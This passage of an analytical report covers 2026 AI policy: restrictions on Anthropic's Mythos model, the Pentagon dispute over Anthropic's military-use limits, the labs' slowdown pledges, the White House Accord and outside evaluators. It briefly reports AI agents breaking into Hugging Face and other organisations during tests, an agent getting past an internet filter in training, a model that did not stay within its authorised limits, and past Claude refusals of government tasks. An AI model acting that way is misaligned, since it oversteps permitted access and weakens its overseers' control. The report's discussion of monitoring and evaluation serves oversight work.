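David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, objected that the restrictions undercut the president's strategy of winning a race with China through innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote. According to Axios, the restrictions could slow American labs but not Chinese ones. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors, because a lab is worth less if the government can delay its most valuable products.

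Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, criticised the measures for nearly the opposite reason, arguing that restricting models just before release doesn't slow frontier development at all. A lab can finish a model and work on the next one while it waits for permission to sell the first.

Both criticisms could be partly right. A short delay mostly affects sales, so it wouldn't cause the immediate loss of technical progress that Sacks feared. But labs pay for research partly with revenue and investment, so repeated or unpredictable delays could slow development later. An 18-day suspension is too short to show how large this effect would be.

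Chatham House also objected to the ban on foreign users, which cut off allies and foreign AI safety institutes from models they could have tested or used for defence. The European Union had negotiated with Anthropic for weeks, received an offer of access to Mythos in early June and lost it within days. A cyberattack on the financial system could easily cross borders, so weakening allied defences might also harm the United States.

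The Stimson Center would rather spend money on resilience than on keeping models away from attackers. Defenders benefit from finding flaws only if somebody fixes them, and software maintainers already struggle to keep up. The administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027. If a government restricted AI models while letting its defences weaken, it would gain little from the delay once similar models became widely available.

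That is a reason to use the delay well, but it doesn't make the delay worthless. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, because it was the first model of its kind. Over 99% of the flaws were unpatched, so even a few months' delay could have protected many systems. The case for restricting Fable is weaker because it had filters, and weaker still if other models on sale could find the same flaws.

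Some people in the industry also defended a government role. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, told Axios that government involvement was "super important" as long as officials balanced safety with broad access. Mark Pincus, an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, supported clear regulation but criticized the administration's actions as "a moving target". A rule set in advance would let a developer plan its tests and release date and give it a reason to make the model safer before submitting it, whereas a developer facing a sudden ban can only negotiate afterwards.

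### Danger, computing power and publicity

Anthropic said it held Mythos back purely for safety, but a lack of computing power could also explain the decision. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that sceptics suspected Anthropic couldn't handle the demand, and that its reliability problems had strengthened this suspicion. The White House's worry about government access is also consistent with a shortage of computing power.

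Whether the company was short of chips affects whether the restriction was a costly signal. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* considers how difficult such signals are to fake. A company that is short of chips has to turn customers away anyway, so it can describe the shortage as restraint at no extra cost. Rivals who suspect this will learn little from the announcement.

In June, Anthropic offered the filtered model to the public but kept the unfiltered one restricted, which is the best evidence against a purely commercial explanation. Both versions used the same underlying model, so they probably needed about the same computing power per answer. A chip shortage could explain why Anthropic served few people in April, but not why it treated the two versions differently in June. Safety concerns do explain that difference, though Anthropic could still have been both short of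 chips and worried about safety in April.

Publicity is a third explanation. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play". Anthropic was considering offers that valued it at more than $900 billion and preparing to go public. Telling investors that a product is too powerful to release is an effective way to advertise it. Investors seem to have taken the claim seriously, since shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and three other security companies fell 5% to 11% after the announcement.

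Independent tests partly supported the doubters. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a major discovery. But detecting one flaw that is already public is easier than finding thousands of unknown ones. According to The Next Web, Mythos had also written a working attack on the FreeBSD flaw without human help.

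There is solid evidence for at least part of the danger. The maintainers of OpenBSD, the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg patched the flaws Anthropic reported. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code that will later let people check that it had the details in April. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI had in 2019, when it was mostly predicting how people might misuse GPT-2. It makes publicity a poor explanation for the whole episode, though it doesn't prove that fifty organisations was the right number.

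Schneier believed both that the Mythos announcement was publicity and that the people panicking about the model were right. A real danger made the publicity more effective. Because a company can gain from a true announcement, the restriction is a weaker signal of the company's intent.

### More caution and more demand in government

The administration became more cautious about other people's use of these models. Before Mythos, it had resisted regulating AI, but by the end of June it had set up a review process and restricted models from two companies. The Stimson Center attributes the change to Mythos.

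It's harder to say whether officials were reacting to the safety claim or to what the model could do. Vance and Bessent's call took place in the week before the announcement, so Anthropic's public decision to restrict Mythos can't have caused it, though the leak or the private briefings could have. Digital Watch says that no independent technical authority had access to the model beforehand, so officials were relying largely on Anthropic's description of the danger, which was itself a safety claim.

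The same claim made the model more attractive to governments. A tool that can find flaws in every major operating system is useful for defence and for attack. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Foreign governments also wanted access, and leaders at the G7 summit discussed a scheme for "trusted partners". Some of this demand was defensive. Using Mythos to repair a government's own systems reduces risk, but offensive use adds a danger that Project Glasswing didn't set out to address.

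The restriction may have increased this demand by making access scarce. But the NSA and the EU would probably have wanted a model with these abilities anyway, so the capability seems to explain most of the demand. They had to negotiate for access only because Anthropic restricted Mythos. A general release would also have given the model to their adversaries.

Anthropic's dispute with the administration makes the effect harder to estimate. The two were already in court over the company's limits on military use, and on 5 June the administration had told agencies to end contracts with companies that set such limits. The dispute may have made officials quicker to suspend Anthropic's models. The request to OpenAI suggests that security concerns also mattered, but it came after the suspension, when officials would have wanted to look consistent.

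The suspension may also affect what developers say about their next models. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in April that the company would keep briefing the government on new models. A developer that warns officials about a dangerous ability now risks having them take the product off the market. That risk makes an honest warning more credible, because the company has something to lose by giving it, but it also gives companies a reason to give fewer warnings. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that labs could try to "game" the tests on which regulation depends. The threat of a sudden ban gives them more reason to do so.

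## Anthropic's limits on military use and the Pentagon's response

While the White House was deciding who could use Mythos, the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's models from its systems because the company wouldn't let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits restricted the government, whereas most safeguards restrict the public or the developer.

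### A limit that Anthropic couldn't enforce

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that the two sides mostly accepted. Anthropic gave military customers looser terms than ordinary customers, allowing them to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

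The limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance were only promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, so it would probably never have known if the military had broken the terms. It also couldn't change or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude as a condition of a new deployment. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not these two. From December to early March, Amodei traded draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Both sides also argued their cases in public.

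| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording into all of the Pentagon's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept it |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses in a public statement |
| 27 February | Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth bans military contractors from doing any business with the company |
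| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the measures before her |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington, D.C. refuses to suspend a second designation under another law |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the second designation, 2–1 |

Hegseth made two conflicting threats in February. If Anthropic refused to provide Claude without limits, he would either designate it a national security risk or compel it to do so under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract wording: "I think we are very close here." Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

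Within days of the ban, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the health department began cutting off Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stayed in place.

Amodei knew about the threatened penalty when he refused, so his refusal is a more convincing costly signal than the restriction on Mythos. The penalty may have harmed Anthropic much less than it feared, because Lin blocked most of the measures within a month. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC interview in which the presenter put Anthropic's value at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November.

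### Who should decide

The government argues mainly that elected leaders and their officers, not a software company, are accountable for how the military fights. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

The Pentagon also worried that a commander under attack might not be able to wait for Anthropic to grant an exception to its limits. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the military could get an exception, but would have to call the company in real time to ask for it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, accepts that a company may decline the Pentagon's business. But he argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that military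 operations become less certain when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. For surveillance, it worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, and that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of separate records that analysts wouldn't have time to combine, but a model could turn them into a profile of every person. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the limits.

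The reliability argument is easier to settle, because the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it. It should also weaken as models improve, while the surveillance argument could get stronger, since a better model would make lawful surveillance more thorough. The government can reply that Congress, rather than Anthropic, should fix an outdated law. That is a good reply to a company that tries to stop the government from acting, but it is weaker when the company only declines to help.

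The two sides still describe the limits differently. In the November interview, Michael said Anthropic's terms also ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Anthropic says it had agreed to give up every restriction except the two limits. Both accounts could be right if Michael was describing the company's existing terms and Anthropic was describing its final offer.

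### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged his actions in two courts. The law at issue before Judge Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into models the military was already using, so its case rested mainly on distrust of the company. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

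The other law covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic might be unable to alter a model already in use. But the company decides how to train Claude, and it could train a future version to refuse work the Pentagon considers lawful. The majority said it had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but those intentions didn't matter under this law.

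The majority also cited past cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, though Anthropic had since resolved them (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). One refusal described in Lin's order happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one. That refusal is weak evidence about how the military version would behave in a war.

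Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, while the request was pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

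#### Was it the limits or the criticism?

The courts also disagreed about what caused the penalties. Lin attributed them to Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court attributed them to its refusal to accept a contract term. If Lin is right, other suppliers could perhaps keep similar limits by staying quiet about them, but if the appeals court is right, the limits alone are enough to bring a penalty.

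The dates don't settle this, because Amodei's refusal was also a public statement. Lin's best evidence is that the Pentagon had accepted the limits for about two years without calling them a security risk. Michael's memo also said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On the other side, Hegseth tied his threat of 24 February to the contract term. By then Amodei had published a long essay and given a newspaper interview on the subject, yet Hegseth was still offering Anthropic a way to avoid the penalty.

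Anthropic's limits on military use and its public criticism probably both contributed to the government's response. The limits are enough to explain why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but not why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude or why military contractors couldn't use it for unrelated work. Anthropic's public criticism better explains those wider penalties.

### What rival suppliers did

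Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It had presumably been negotiating before then, so it may have wanted the contract regardless of what happened to Anthropic. But it gained from Anthropic's restraint, and it gave the Pentagon an alternative just as Anthropic was refusing to loosen its limits.

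OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In a memo to his staff, later published by The Information, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He isn't a neutral judge, since his company had just lost the business to OpenAI. Whether OpenAI matched Anthropic's restraint depends on what the layer blocks and who can switch it off. If OpenAI controls it and it blocks autonomous attacks, it could be a stronger safeguard than Anthropic's clause, which nobody could enforce. But it wouldn't prevent any use the Pentagon wanted if the Pentagon can switch it off.

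The appeals court held that a supplier can be a risk because it builds restrictions into its model, even with good motives, and the same reasoning could also apply to a layer that OpenAI controlled. Anthropic argues more broadly in its request for a rehearing that the ruling could reach "every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The Pentagon can choose which suppliers to use this power against, so avoiding it may depend on staying on good terms with the Pentagon.

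OpenAI and Google employees signed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Several technology trade associations also filed briefs. Associations representing government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared the government would treat them similarly without any findings or process.

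That fear gives other developers a reason not to match Anthropic's limits, because a major customer was punishing Anthropic for the safeguard. Hegseth's order of 9 January had also made "any lawful use" a standard term for every supplier. To set the same limits, even a company that privately agreed with Anthropic would have had to give up military sales or negotiate an exception.

### The directive of 5 June

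In June, Trump extended the Pentagon's approach to the rest of the national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to adopt AI faster, use several suppliers and make sure no company can block, disable or degrade a system the military depends on. It also bars companies from materially modifying such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

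Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with these policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors. An agency can grant exceptions of up to a year for needs such as military operations, testing or sharing intelligence about threats, but must report each one to the White House.

The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic or directly mention limits on use. The law firm Crowell & Moring nevertheless reads it as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). That seems fair, because a clause banning a use could count as a way to prevent that use. But a single refusal might not amount to a repeated pattern, and Anthropic could argue that a contractual limit gives it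 no actual ability to stop the government's use.

The memorandum's effect is hard to separate from that of the supply chain designations, under which the Pentagon had started removing Claude three months earlier. Outside the Pentagon, the National Security Agency was reportedly working with Anthropic on Mythos, as Chatham House mentioned in July. This suggests that the memorandum hadn't ended all national security work with the company in its first month. The memorandum's exceptions or its requirement for a repeated pattern could explain this.

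The memorandum also overlaps with some of Anthropic's concerns. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and it forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". That ban doesn't cover the surveillance Anthropic objected to, which current law allows. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's promises on constitutional rights as lip service.

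The government can also change which uses are permitted. Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. Crowell & Moring warned that the update could radically change the American approach to warfare with AI. A supplier that agreed to "all lawful uses" in February therefore agreed in advance to uses that a later policy might allow.

### What changed in the military's use of AI

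The clearest change is in who supplies the Pentagon's models. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. In November, Michael said the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for war or supply chain activities.

The change took months. According to CNBC, the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. That continued use suggests that officials considered losing Claude immediately more dangerous than keeping it for a while. It doesn't prove that they thought Claude was safe, because a military can't replace its software quickly.

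There is less evidence that the government now uses AI in ways that Anthropic would have refused. During the Iran war, the military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools but said that humans made the final decisions. If that is accurate, this use complied with Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" also doesn't show that it was planning either of the uses Anthropic ruled out. It may have objected on principle to a supplier having a veto, or wanted to be able to choose those uses later.

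The public record doesn't show whether the government has used any company's model for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Much of the relevant work is classified, and Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude even when it was the supplier. So it isn't known whether Anthropic's limits ever prevented anything, or whether the move to other suppliers has led the government to take more risk.

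## The slowdown pledges of September 2026 and what followed

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. This is the clearest case so far of one leading lab publicly responding to another's safety pledge, but both labs were already changing their practices. Over the summer, their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and both companies had paused some of their training.

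| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces its own pauses |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay, and Altman and Elon Musk endorse it |
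| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses more work on its most capable models |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that six METR staff are working inside the company |
| 5 November | METR reports that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four assessors |
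| 22 November | OpenAI proposes a shared measure of progress |

### Responses to incidents and responses to the pledge

The August pauses came before Amodei's essay, so they can't be responses to it. OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

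OpenAI's September pause came within two weeks of the essay, but it also followed an incident. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent had got past an internet filter during training on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. Either account would be enough to explain the pause. Altman's pledge may also have made OpenAI quicker to stop, since continuing would have looked bad so soon after he endorsed a slower pace.

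OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is evidence of caution about release rather than of slower research.

On 15 September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, but said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If those concerns were the real reason for the delay, Meta acted more cautiously than its position on an industry slowdown would suggest.

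### What Amodei asked for and what others endorsed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The Hugging Face attack had also shown what a large group of badly aligned agents could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every leading lab to act as if the attack had happened to it.

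He had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He argued that researchers would have had little use for extra time in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Current models show many of the failures that safety researchers want to understand. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if labs spent the time on safety.

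His plan has three steps:

- Each leading lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei said that limits on speed would require the whole industry to take part, and that some of the agreements would be legally difficult without government support. He also said that pacing didn't mean halting training. So Anthropic could keep its promise without slowing down, although Amodei plainly wanted the industry to slow.

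Altman agreed that labs needed to "pace the frontier" and said of the evaluators, "we will do the same", according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during one of OpenAI's own tests.

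According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, also supported the call, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it.

Agreeing with an essay requires very little, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk accepted the full plan. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and xAI had raised $20 billion to expand. Altman's promise about evaluators is the most useful endorsement as evidence, because outsiders could later compare it with what OpenAI did. But Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing pacing a great deal in recent weeks, so the essay may have prompted him to announce something he was already considering.

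In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people, and create a wider mechanism for pacing. Amodei said Anthropic had begun following this framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise those steps over time. He still considered stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

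### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a page long and commits its signatories to four layers of control. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company must:

- monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they don't hack into or access systems in unintended ways;
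- give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee this work and receive the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards. The Accord says that turning these steps into law "may make sense" later. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary for now, though Trump called it "morally binding".

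The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Executives from Microsoft, Amazon, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Huang and Zuckerberg could sign without changing their views on a slowdown, because the Accord sets no limit on speed. It also requires much less of evaluators than Amodei's plan does. An accounting firm could satisfy it by testing the monitoring system once a year and reporting to the board. None of the four layers gives the outside evaluator employee-like access or requires a public report. By the logic of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a report that only the board sees would do little to sustain pacing.

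The clause about hacking closely follows the summer's incidents. This suggests that the incidents shaped the Accord at least as much as Amodei's essay did, though the clause on outside evaluators could reflect either influence.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic kept its promise within about five weeks. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

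Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

METR is the only organisation with this level of access. Anthropic has created two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without the company's approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier see less, carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit working on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

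These terms seem to have improved during the negotiations. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. METR had published proposals the day before, asking labs to allow private interviews with staff and quick publication.

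Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes METR's position sound stronger than it is, because banks don't choose their regulators, while Anthropic chose METR and isn't required by law to keep it there.

METR accepts donations but no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies let it use their models for free. Its embedded team does not share its work with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This protects Anthropic's secrets and may also help the team stay independent.

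### OpenAI's evaluators

OpenAI announced its programme two months after Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work of the four organisations:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and test whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
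- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and separately assess its monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

The access goes well beyond what outside testers usually get. Depending on the task, it can include source code, training data, saved versions of unfinished models and discussions with the researchers responsible. METR can set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI selected.

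Apollo's agreement is the easiest to compare with Anthropic's because Apollo published its terms. The table draws on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, which quotes Apollo's terms at length, and on the coverage of Anthropic's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Continuing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
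| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers' intentions |
| Contact with staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, apart from restricted categories | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with staff who aren't pre-approved |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR can publicly criticise | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

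Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning about a model, Apollo would need a document or OpenAI's confirmation to publish the claim. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes problems easier to keep private when they are hard to document.

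Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where evaluators could find concerns that nobody thought to raise in an interview. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

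Goodfire's independence is less clear than that of the others. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, because its findings mainly go to OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of a later sale gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

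Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI chose credible partners but hasn't met Altman's commitment to employee-like access. That seems right, because employees can usually read colleagues' messages and speak to them without the company's permission. Calling the programme a "first phase" leaves OpenAI room to meet the commitment later.

#### Did OpenAI match Anthropic?

Altman's words are unusually direct evidence of matching, because he named a rival's commitment and promised to copy it. But OpenAI had let outside evaluators in before the pledge. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent a researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, though they were escorted on site and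 their OpenAI devices stayed there. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The pilot began the next day, so OpenAI had probably arranged it before learning this. OpenAI therefore probably did not get the idea of embedded evaluators from the attack or from Amodei's pledge.

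OpenAI presented the November agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise. It may have preferred to cite the Accord because the Accord sets a lower standard. Altman's promise could still have made the programme larger or quicker. Apollo also has better publication rights than the pilot evaluators had, since it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It isn't clear how much of that improvement came from Altman's promise and how much from evaluators pressing for better terms.

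Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have announced evaluators with employee-like access by the end of November. All three signed the Accord, which requires an outside assessment but not this level of access. Google and xAI had supported Amodei's call in September but apparently hadn't yet adopted its most concrete part, which was to give evaluators this access.

### METR's study of Anthropic's speed

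METR began studying Anthropic's progress on 12 August, a month before the essay. Over 11 weeks, it examined training and computing data, test results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work was separate from the embedded evaluators the company had promised.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR put the range at 1.3 to 3 times and applied the finding only to well-specified tasks.

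Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's progress on the index had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considered this figure very uncertain. By that estimate, if Anthropic's overall speed had doubled, it would have worked at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. People still led the research and mostly used AI as an assistant. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees answered quickly and speeding up one person's tasks speeds up the company by less.

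The unreleased models made a large difference to the estimate. Anthropic's documentation had reported a speedup of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher, partly because it included newer models. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Outsiders who relied on release dates and public scores would therefore have missed much of the acceleration.

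The estimate could still be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR saw no convincing sign that a shortage of computing power, data or ideas would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, though its view on this changed several times.

#### Redactions and Anthropic's reply

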